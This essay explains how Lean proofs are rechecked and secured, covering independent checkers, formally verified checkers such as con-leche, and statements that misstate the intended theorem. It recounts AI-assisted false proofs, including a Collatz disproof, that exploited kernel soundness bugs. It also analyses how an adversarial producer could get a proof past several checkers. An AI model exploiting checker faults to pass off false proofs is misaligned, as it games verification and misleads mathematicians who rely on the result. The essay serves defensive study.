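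A user who doesn't want to rely on Lean's own kernel can export the proof and have an independent checker verify it. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people writing their own checkers, describes the process. A program called lean4export writes the theorem and everything it depends on to a file. The checker goes through the file one declaration at a time. For each theorem, it infers the type of the proof object and compares it with the statement, as in the example above. It must also check datatype definitions. Finally, it prints the statements the user asked to see.

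The exporter doesn't have to be trustworthy either. If it garbles a proof, the checker rejects the file. If it writes down a different theorem, the user can notice this in the printed statement.

One such checker is nanoda, written in Rust. According to its documentation, *nanoda lib*, users list the axioms they permit. This is necessary because a single false axiom can make every statement provable. By default, nanoda stops as soon as it finds an axiom that isn't on the list. Most users permit Lean's three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice.

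ammkrn writes that building a checker is "not an afternoon project" but is within reach of amateurs. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests such programs, bears this out. In late November 2026, Lean's arena listed 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program, in languages that included Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The largest test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose export file takes up 5.9 gigabytes. By the site's calculations, the official kernel needed 33.7 minutes of processor time and nanoda 16 minutes. The fastest checker needed 63 seconds.

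According to Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. But comparing checkers doesn't reveal an error they share. A report quoted by skybrian describes a repository that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also passed a week-old version of nanoda, another checker.

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean reference's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the second group. For honest work, it is usually enough that Lean reports success and lists no unexpected axioms. The tool lean4checker can also replay the stored proofs through Lean's kernel, which catches theorems that a script added without a check.

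For suspect proofs, the reference recommends the tool comparator. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because building a Lean project runs code that could take over the computer or change how Lean reads the statement. Outside the sandbox, comparator replays the exported proof with Lean's kernel, nanoda or both, and checks that it proves the trusted statement. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and at least one of the checkers.

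### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagines that somebody hands over computer files and says they contain a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Pollack divides the problem of believing this claim into two questions.

To ask "Is it a theorem?" is to ask whether the files contain a valid derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can answer. The recipient can believe the machine's answer after reading and understanding a simple checker instead of the proof. This works only if the checker is easier to read than the proofs. Pollack recalls J Moore's remark that for years the code of the theorem prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

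Answering "What theorem is it?" means deciding whether the formal statement expresses Fermat's last theorem. No machine can do this, because one side of the comparison is informal. A reader has to understand the logic and read the statement, any assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, but can skip lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof. In the earlier example, the reader has to know what ∧ and → mean but can ignore `h` and the three functions.

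Even this reading depends on software, because some program has to translate between the text the reader sees and the data structure the checker works on. Pollack complains that people often overlook this when they call the kernel the only critical part of an LCF-style system.

Pollack was also answering a well-known attack on formal proofs. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, as the community examines it, whereas people can only accept a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Pollack agreed with their account of mathematicians but argued that nobody has to accept a machine-checked proof blindly, because many people can recheck a stored proof with different programs and compare results. This was hard in practice at the time because proof assistants rarely implemented exactly the same logic. Pollack reports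 that experts laughed at the idea of exchanging proofs "in the same logic". Lean's export format has removed this obstacle for Lean users, but not for exchanging proofs between different systems.

Pollack hoped to show that believing a formal proof raises no more philosophical problems than believing an ordinary one, but concedes that the attempt fails. The checker runs on a physical machine, and our knowledge of that machine comes from physics and experiment. One could try proving the hardware and the compiler correct, but that proof would be too long to read and would itself need a trusted checker. Pollack considers it unlikely that a fault in the platform would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would produce the same error. This argument is convincing for accidental faults, but less so if the proof's producer knows the platforms and looks for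 weaknesses they share.

### Why checkers do not stay small

Complete proof objects can become enormous, especially when they contain calculations. The basic definition of the natural numbers represents 3 as S(S(S(0))), where S means "add one". With this notation, a step-by-step proof that 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 takes about a million steps.

Many systems therefore adopt what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the *Poincaré Principle*, under which an equation of a suitable kind needs no proof if an algorithm can check it. The proof object contains only the equation, and the checker does the calculation. Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that this puts "somewhat of a strain" on the de Bruijn criterion, but they argue that it is acceptable because the basic steps of computation are simple.

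The same approach works for much longer calculations. The proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map, involves 633 configurations and millions of cases. One can define a program inside the logic and prove that every configuration it accepts has the required property. The checker then runs the program, so nobody has to write out every case.

An ordinary computer search doesn't achieve this. De Bruijn discusses a search that reports 24,103 solutions to a puzzle. Even proofs that the program, the compiler and the hardware design are correct would show only that there are 24,103 solutions if the program produces that number on an ideal machine. His remedy was to have the search program write out an ordinary proof that a checker could read.

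Designers have to choose how much of a calculation to store. Pollack suggests recording the route that the original calculation took, which makes the file larger but lets the checker follow the route without searching. The hints in an LRAT proof make the same trade-off. Sometimes a better proof avoids the calculation. The Ackermann function grows so fast that nobody could compute its value for 100, but one can show that this value minus itself is zero by proving that n − n = 0 for every n.

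Each shortcut adds something to the trusted base:

| How the calculation enters the proof | What the user must also trust |
|---|---|
| The proof object contains every step | Nothing more |
| The kernel evaluates the expression by its basic rules | The kernel's evaluation procedure |
| The kernel uses built-in arithmetic | Code for calculating with large numbers |
| Lean compiles the program and runs it | Lean's compiler and all substitute code in the libraries |

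Lean's kernel has built-in operations for natural numbers and text. Independent checkers need equivalents, which they usually take from the programming language they are written in. As ammkrn notes, running several checkers therefore also tests their arithmetic libraries against each other.

Relying on compiled code requires more trust. Lean's libraries sometimes replace a function with faster code that is supposed to give the same results. Suppose a function's definition gives 49 for the input 7, but the faster code returns 48. The kernel can prove that the value is 49, and Lean can also accept 48 from the compiled code, which together give 48 = 49. Independent checkers can't recheck a step that relies on compiled code, because they don't include Lean's compiler. When PBLean runs its checker as compiled code to handle large graphs, it therefore doesn't fully meet the de Bruijn criterion.

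Lean at least records the result of compiled code as an axiom, which appears when the user lists the axioms behind a theorem. Since version 4.29.0, Lean's general tactic for proofs that rely on compiled code has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so readers can see which results they are taking on trust.

### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-carrying code*, from computer security, was an early case in which the producer might be malicious. An untrusted supplier sends a machine-language program with a proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient runs it only if the proof passes a check. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, set out to build the smallest useful checker for this purpose.

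They first had to define safety. Let r be the contents of the processor's registers and m the contents of its memory, and write (r, m) ↦ (r′, m′) if one instruction takes the machine from the first state to the second. The definition gives no next state for an illegal instruction or for access to forbidden memory. A state (r, m) is safe if the machine can never get stuck:

for all r′ and m′: if (r, m) ↦* (r′, m′), then (r′, m′) ↦ (r″, m″) for some r″ and m″

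Here ↦* means any number of steps. A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever the recipient loads it into memory. The proof shows only that the program stays within these limits, not that it does what its user wants.

The supplier may send any proof, but the axioms and the statement to be proved are built into the recipient's checker. Otherwise, a supplier could add an axiom that proves everything and use it to "prove" any program safe, or could prove an irrelevant statement instead.

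The whole trusted base is 2,668 lines. Of these, 803 are a C program, and only 167 lines of that program check types. The other 1,865 lines contain the axioms and definitions, and 1,465 of them, more than half of the trusted base, describe the instructions of the Sparc processor. Appel and colleagues cite counts of 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines for various Java virtual machines, which also run programs from untrusted sources.

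To keep the total this low, Appel and colleagues had to weigh the size of the program against the size of the definitions. Twelf, the tool they used to develop proofs, lets users leave out details and fills them in automatically, but the code that does this is about 5,000 lines long. If Twelf had written out all the missing details, the definitions would have grown from about 1,700 lines to 11,000. They rewrote the definitions by hand instead, which added only 124 lines. For arithmetic, they added 55 lines to the program to calculate with 32-bit numbers, which saved millions of lines of axioms.

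They described only part of the processor's instruction set and treated every other instruction as illegal. The checker therefore rejects some safe programs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

A small trusted base can still contain errors. Appel and colleagues cite a study of early Java-enabled browsers that found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, their checker would contain nearly one such bug. The comparison is rough, since most of their lines are definitions rather than program code, but it shows why somebody has to read those lines.

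### The criterion and the LCF design

When a proof succeeds, an LCF-style system leaves a theorem inside a running program, while a system that stores proofs leaves a file. As Paulson puts it, someone who completely distrusts the file can write a checker for it, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic.

The recipient of a suspicious proof can check a proof object without running any of the supplier's code, because the object is only data. Rerunning the supplier's script on the recipient's own LCF-style system is riskier, because the script is a program, and in HOL Light a hostile script can forge theorems. Rerunning it also repeats any search it contains. Pollack rejects the alternative of having the supplier's system cryptographically sign every theorem it has checked, arguing that a checker should accept a theorem only after checking a proof of it.

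The drawback of storing proofs is the space they take. Milner had discarded them for lack of computer memory. Mathlib's export file now fits easily on an ordinary laptop, but the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is too large for one. Paulson, whose system follows the LCF design, observes that proofs have grown as fast as computers and that Coq users rely on many tricks to keep their proof objects manageable. De Bruijn objected to systems that fill a gap in an argument and then throw the proof away, calling them "black box systems" and "slightly against the ethical principles of justification".

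Pollack recommends combining the two designs by building the independent checker in the LCF style, so that only a few lines of it are critical.

Paulson's main complaint is that both designs ignore the script. A mathematician who doesn't trust computers gains little from a second program, which is "still a great heap of computer code". Paulson wants scripts that people can read, with the intermediate statements written out. Readers could then follow the argument themselves, and might notice a wrong definition because the steps of the proof wouldn't go as they expected.

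## Faults in proof checkers, and checkers that are themselves proved sound

Rechecking a stored proof helps only if the checkers are sound. In July 2026, two separately written checkers for Lean accepted the same false proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. By July 2026, extensive testing had produced no counterexample.

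On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short derivation of `False`, a statement that should have no proof and from which everything follows, and reported the fault. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers posted a fix one hour after the report. A corrected release came out the same day.

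The fault was in the kernel's handling of nested datatypes, which use the type being defined inside another type. The second definition below is an example:

```
inductive Labelled (n : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | mk : α → Labelled n α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Labelled 7 Tree → Tree
```

`Labelled` stores one object of type α. Its definition also takes a number n, but the stored data doesn't depend on n, which makes n a *phantom* parameter. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a node that contains a `Labelled 7 Tree`. The kernel handles this type by building a special copy of `Labelled` for trees and checking that copy. The copy has a field for a tree but doesn't contain the 7, so the kernel never checked that the expression in place of the 7 was a number, or even that it had a type. A carefully chosen meaningless expression there led to a proof of `False`. The fix was to check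 these arguments too.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger this fault, because Lean's front end checks the arguments before they reach the kernel. But Lean also lets users write programs that construct definitions and send them straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or modify the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

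Nanoda did check the phantom arguments, but it had an unrelated fault. An expression that extracts a component from a structure names the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof had such an expression in the position that Lean's kernel never inspected. The old nanoda inspected the expression but wrongly accepted it.

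Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, another Lean developer, suggests that both faults were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them. Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with using GPT-5.6 Sol that month to help find a different kernel fault, which the developers fixed on 22 July.

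A third checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its datatype code is ported from the kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares other bugs with the kernel.

### How much protection a second checker adds

Let A and B be the events that a first and a second checker accept a given false proof. Then

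P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose each of two checkers accepts one false proof in a thousand. If their faults are independent, the second accepts one in a thousand of the false proofs that the first accepts, so both accept only one false proof in a million. If the second is a port of the first and accepts half of the false proofs that the first accepts, both accept one false proof in 2,000, which is 500 times as many.

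Programs written by different people don't necessarily fail independently either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which 27 people wrote programs for the same specification without consulting each other. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for everyone.

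These figures also assume that the false proofs arise by accident. A producer that searches for faults can run its own copies of both checkers and submit only what passes. Suppose it tries a million false proofs, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of passing both. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The recipient sees only the successful proof. A producer that knows a fault in each of two checkers may not need luck, since it can build one proof that exploits both faults, as the Collatz proof did.

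The protection a second checker gives against such a producer depends on how often both checkers have an exploitable fault at the same time. If each has one 10% of the time, independently, both do 1% of the time. That is a tenfold improvement over a single checker, but 1% is still far higher than one in a million. The improvement is smaller if the producer uses the same AI model to find faults in both checkers, or if users are slow to install fixes. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs.

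Lean's developers have responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena had five in February 2026, according to Breitner (2026), and 36 by late November. Not all of them are independent, because several share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, for example, describes a program that started as a copy of nanoda.

The Arena tests each checker on valid proofs, which it should accept, and on 97 invalid ones, which it should reject. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. A checker may decline a test, which doesn't count as an error. The developers have added tests based on the Collatz fault. Lean's results show that in late November the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while a checker written in Fortran accepted six. A perfect score rules out only the faults that somebody has thought to test for, and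 a hostile producer may look for others.

### Has an independent checker ever caught a fault?

On 30 July 2026, five days after Kumar published the false disproof, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down. In the Collatz case, independent checking failed too. Paulson also blamed the practice of storing proof objects for the fault, because the systems that do so are the ones that seem to need complicated datatypes in their kernels.

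De Moura published evidence on the other side two days later. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found further programming mistakes in Lean's kernel by searching it with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The developers made six fixes as a result. Lean (2026) classifies three of these as fixes for soundness bugs and a fourth as possibly one. Only one of the six fixed a bug that could let a false proof past comparator, the tool for checking suspect proofs, if comparator used Lean's kernel alone. Exporting the proof and replaying it with the same kernel in a clean process already protected against the other soundness bugs.

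By September Selsam had found three more ways to prove `False`, this time with OpenAI's internal models, and nanoda's record was no longer perfect. Lean (2026) describes all three:

- The kernel kept a record of expressions it had found to be equal and merged the entries. If it had confirmed a = b and b = c, it also treated a and c as equal. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so the answer for a and c could depend on which questions came first. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency in two different false proofs, and nanoda rejected both.
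- When the kernel couldn't tell whether an expression was a logical statement, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. The developers believe that lean4lean did not have this fault, although it is the less independent of the two checkers.
- The third fault was in the software underneath the kernel and did not affect checkers that run without it.

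These cases show that an independent checker can reject false proofs that a kernel accepts, so Paulson's observation no longer holds in its general form. But the false proofs came from a deliberate search for kernel faults, so they are not examples of a second checker exposing a proof that somebody had offered as genuine. Paulson's point about complexity also stands, because the Collatz fault involved nested datatypes, which HOL Light constructs outside its kernel.

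Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean's checkers before 2026. By December he had seen no AI agent try to exploit one without explicit instructions, though he had seen publicity stunts meant to look like such attempts. He still concluded that the real solution was a verified checker, one that has itself been proved sound.

### Why a soundness proof needs a stronger assumption

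Ordinary mathematics is more than strong enough to prove a SAT proof checker sound. Proof assistants are harder to prove sound because their logics can express most of mathematics, including reasoning about proofs. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem therefore applies. A consistent theory strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

Suppose that a checker accepts every valid proof in a theory T, and that T proves the statement "this checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1". If T had a valid proof of 0 = 1, the checker would accept it. The statement therefore implies that T is consistent, so T would have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this can happen only if T is inconsistent. Such a proof wouldn't be reassuring, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

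The solution is to assume something that T itself cannot prove. Wiedijk's research proposal *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* suggests proving that if the logic is consistent, the program never accepts a proof of `False`. This conditional theorem is still valuable because the assumption takes only a few lines to state, while the program is hundreds of lines long and much more likely to contain a mistake.

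In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to prove such a theorem about a simplified version of its own kernel. He added an axiom that there is a collection larger than the set of all subsets of an infinite set, and also larger than the set of all subsets of anything smaller than itself. This leaves enough room to interpret every type in HOL, which shows that the logic is consistent. Wiedijk notes that the simplified kernel couldn't check existing HOL proofs because it lacked features they needed, and that Harrison had translated the program into logical definitions by hand.

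These proofs also seem circular, since a faulty checker might accept a false proof of its own soundness. Wiedijk considers this so unlikely that it matters only philosophically, because people also pay attention to the proof. This reasoning is less reassuring when an AI system writes a proof too long for people to follow. Checking the soundness proof with other programs as well partly addresses the problem.

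### Candle and lean4lean

Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, which Paulson calls "the ultimate" choice for soundness. Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen and colleagues presented it in 2022. Like the SAT proof checker cake_lpr, it uses the verified CakeML compiler. Its developers proved in HOL4 that every theorem Candle's running machine code outputs is valid in higher-order logic, given the axioms in force.

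The theorem covers any code users type, so it rules out the forgeries that OCaml makes possible in the original HOL Light. It assumes that HOL4 checked the proof correctly, that the models of the processor and operating system are accurate, and that there are sets large enough to interpret HOL's types. Gödel's theorem makes the last assumption unavoidable.

Verifying a checker for Lean is more difficult because its logic has many more built-in rules. Carneiro began lean4lean partly for this purpose. In a discussion with other Lean users, recorded in Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023), he named two theorems to prove:

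1. Everything the kernel accepts is a theorem of LeanTT, a mathematical description of Lean's logic.
2. LeanTT has a model in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, together with an infinite series of *universes*. `False` is therefore not a theorem of LeanTT.

Universes are very large sets that serve a similar purpose to the collection in Harrison's axiom. Carneiro worried more about the first theorem than the second, because a big program leaves a lot of room for trivial errors.

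*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports a correctness proof for parts of the kernel. The checker can handle all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The verification work had already exposed one soundness bug, but not the Collatz fault, because the proof did not yet cover datatypes. De Moura says that Carneiro would have found the fault when trying to complete that part. In early December Breitner mentioned rumours that the proof about Lean's logic had been finished by AI but not yet published.

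### Justifying every step of every run

Breitner didn't want to wait for lean4lean, so on 30 July 2026 he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps as it ran. Such a checker needs no general soundness proof. It is in effect a certifying program, because it returns evidence for every proof it accepts.

The design started from nanoda and added a small LCF-style kernel for set theory. Every Lean expression e has a meaning [e], which is a set. Whenever the checker simplified e to e′, it also had to prove in the small kernel that

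[e] = [e′]

Whenever it worked out that e has type t, it had to prove that

[e] ∈ [t]

If the main checker made a mistake, it would fail to produce one of these proofs and would have to stop. An accepted proof would therefore depend only on the small kernel, its set theory and the translation of the Lean statement into sets.

After several weeks the program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but Breitner judged that it would never be efficient enough for practical use. It had to construct and pass around large statements about sets, and the small kernel needed facts that an ordinary checker doesn't have to establish again.

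The expression (fun x => x + 1) 3 applies the function "add one" to 3. An ordinary checker replaces it with 3 + 1, because it has already confirmed that the whole expression has a type, and the typing rules allow this only if the first part is a function and 3 is a suitable argument. The small kernel can't make this inference. It may have established that the value of the whole expression is a natural number, but that doesn't show that 3 is in the function's domain. The program therefore had to work out the types of both parts again before each such step. Breitner calls this extra work the "certification tax".

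Breitner abandoned the checker but kept a by-product. Lean's kernel handles a nested datatype by translating it into a group of simpler types, and his program also produced ordinary Lean proofs that the translated version obeys the right rules. He extended this into a separate tool, lean-inductive-models, which can construct any Lean datatype, with the necessary proofs, from five basic ones. Paulson had recommended this kind of construction. The tool also caught both of the false proofs that the OpenAI agent had based on the kernel's record of equal expressions.

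### Con-leche and con-ron

Breitner's next checker, con-leche, does have a general soundness proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is:

for every environment E: if con-leche accepts E, then E has a model in set theory

An environment is a collection of definitions, axioms and theorems with their proofs. In a model, each type corresponds to a set, and each proof of a statement corresponds to a member of that statement's set. The set for `False` is empty, so con-leche can't accept an environment with a proof of `False`, because the empty set would then have a member. This argument also covers faults that nobody has discovered, which testing can't do.

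The proof follows Carneiro's model and assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Lean's official kernel has checked the proof, so anyone who relies on the proof also trusts that this particular check was correct. The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into machine code or the *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and large numbers while the program runs.

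The soundness proof doesn't make the checker slow. In late November con-leche needed 17 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, about half as much as the official kernel, according to Lean's Arena. It doesn't write a justification for each step, because the soundness proof covers every run. It accepted none of the Arena's 97 invalid proofs, though it declined three of them. It accepted only 144 of the 150 valid proofs, which is consistent with the theorem because it guarantees soundness but not completeness. When the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, con-leche was among the checkers that Lean users turned to.

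To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for proving facts about Rust programs in Lean, to show that con-ron *refines* con-leche's algorithm, meaning that it does only what the algorithm allows. So if con-ron accepts an environment, the algorithm accepts it too, and the theorem about models applies. This reasoning assumes that Aeneas represents Rust programs correctly, that the Rust compiler and runtime work, and that the assumptions of con-leche's own proof hold.

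Con-ron is as closely related to con-leche as lean4lean is to the official kernel, but here the relationship is less of a problem. The two programs share an algorithm that Breitner's project has proved sound, and they differ in their compilers and runtimes, which have no such proof. De Moura considers it very unlikely that both sets of tools contain the same bug, so he recommends running both checkers.

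Since October 2026 Lean has included the checkers nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron, and one command rechecks a project with all four and the official kernel. De Moura writes that the current method of exporting everything and checking it again doesn't scale to very large projects. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and another project has more than 50 million. De Moura wants more compact export files, and checkers that process only what has changed.

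### The software and hardware beneath the checker

A proof checker based on a sound algorithm can still give a wrong answer if the program that runs differs from the verified algorithm. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated such a difference in Lean. The company's researchers found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

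The bug affected a function that extracts part of a string. Given a request for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition returned the empty string, since there is no text there, but the compiled version returned the whole original string. Lean could prove that the result was empty by ordinary evaluation, and that it was "a truly marvelous proof" by running the compiled code. Together these proofs make an empty string equal to a nonempty one, and from that contradiction the researchers "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

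The kernel was not at fault. The proof relied on `native_decide`, a command that accepts the result of compiled code, so listing the proof's axioms would have revealed the extra one. A developer proposed a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report, and the remaining difference between the two versions disappeared five days later.

The third of Selsam's faults affected the official kernel without any such axiom. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits, so enough references could make it overflow and start again. The runtime might then free memory that the kernel was still using, and other data could take its place. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False`, even if the kernel's logical rules were correct, because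 the kernel would be applying them to corrupted data. The developers changed the counter so that it freezes instead of overflowing.

Arithmetic libraries are another source of errors. Lean uses GMP to calculate with large numbers, and versions of GMP before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases. Since September, Lean's build process has refused these versions by default. The developers have also built a variant of the kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the program if it detects corruption.

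Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading source code can't rule out sabotage. He described a C compiler with two alterations. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both alterations to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete them from the source, because anyone who compiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

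A compiler could treat a proof checker the same way and make it accept one particular false proof. Neither reading the checker's source nor proving facts about it would reveal this. David A. Wheeler developed a defence called *diverse double-compiling*. One compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and always produces the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. An alteration would cause a mismatch unless the second compiler contained it too, so this defence also depends on the two compilers being independent.

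Unlike con-leche's proof, Candle's covers the machine code. A back door inserted into Candle by an altered compiler would contradict the theorem, unless the compiler had also corrupted the HOL4 system that checked the theorem.

Proofs about machine code still rely on a model of the processor. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) recalls that formal proofs gave no protection against Spectre and Meltdown, because processors behaved differently from the models. These attacks leak secret data but don't change the results of calculations, so they wouldn't by themselves make a checker accept a false proof. Other hardware faults do change results. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers when dividing certain numbers. Rerunning a checker on the same chip would repeat such an error, but running it on a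 processor of a different design would probably expose it.

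## Whether the checked statement is the one that was meant

Even if the logic is consistent, the checker is sound and the processor works, an accepted proof shows only that a particular formal statement is true. It doesn't answer Pollack's question, "What theorem is it?" Running more checkers doesn't help, because they all check the same statement and can't compare it with what mathematicians mean by "Fermat's Last Theorem", which isn't in the file.

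Formalising the intention would produce a second formal statement. A checker could confirm that the two are equivalent, but a person would still have to decide whether the second matches the intention. Lean's reference manual likewise warns that Lean can't establish whether a proved statement is the intended one.

### Small errors in formal statements

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, shows how easily a statement goes wrong in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is at least 3. Buzzard's example is essentially this:

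```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

Lean accepts this definition because a definition only introduces a statement, without asserting that it is true. The statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Here the error makes the statement too strong, and anyone who tried to prove it would soon notice. An error that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a case from Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The condition p + q = n, if written as p + q − n = 0, therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfy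 it for every even n from 6 upwards, and this version of the conjecture has a trivial proof.

All six kernel checks in an online version of comparator correctly accepted Karazoupis's proof, which is a valid proof of the statement submitted. But of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, only the number 6 equals 3 + 3.

Default values cause similar trouble. Functions in Lean have to return something for every input, so Mathlib's developers chose a value where mathematicians would leave the function undefined, such as 0 for 1/0. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which an equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation is x + y = n, there is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 always solve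 it. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so r becomes 1 and Lean accepts the remark, even though the r defined in the textbook doesn't exist.

For more complicated equations, no algorithm can determine in every case whether n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem. Bastounis and colleagues extend this result and conclude that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem. Their theorem applies to a translator that must decide every case correctly. A translator that is allowed to reject texts can require a proof that n exists before it uses the definition. It would reject some meaningful texts, as a sound but incomplete checker rejects some correct answers. Requiring a proof would solve the problem of undefined objects but not the general problem of faithful translation, since a translator can also render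 one well-defined statement as another, such as "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many primes".

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any Lean project, especially an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* also quotes them. In substance they are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
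2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the first needs a reader who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

That reader may have a lot to read, because a formal statement depends on definitions, which depend on further definitions. If all of them are in Mathlib, where experts have reviewed them, only the last few lines are new. But Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions for much of modern mathematics. In November 2026, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, all of them used only to state the conjecture.

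The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a finished proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem is that each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that matter for the statement. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

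Buzzard considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list of finite simple groups. The formal theorem would then be false, so nobody could prove it. But a proof would still go through if a definition were too broad, because that makes the list longer and the theorem weaker. To rule this out, someone has to read the definitions or prove further facts about them, such as that every group on the list is finite and simple.

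Answering the second question can require a large machine, even though the question sounds trivial. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile the code in a sandbox on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't say anything about its work until he saw the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

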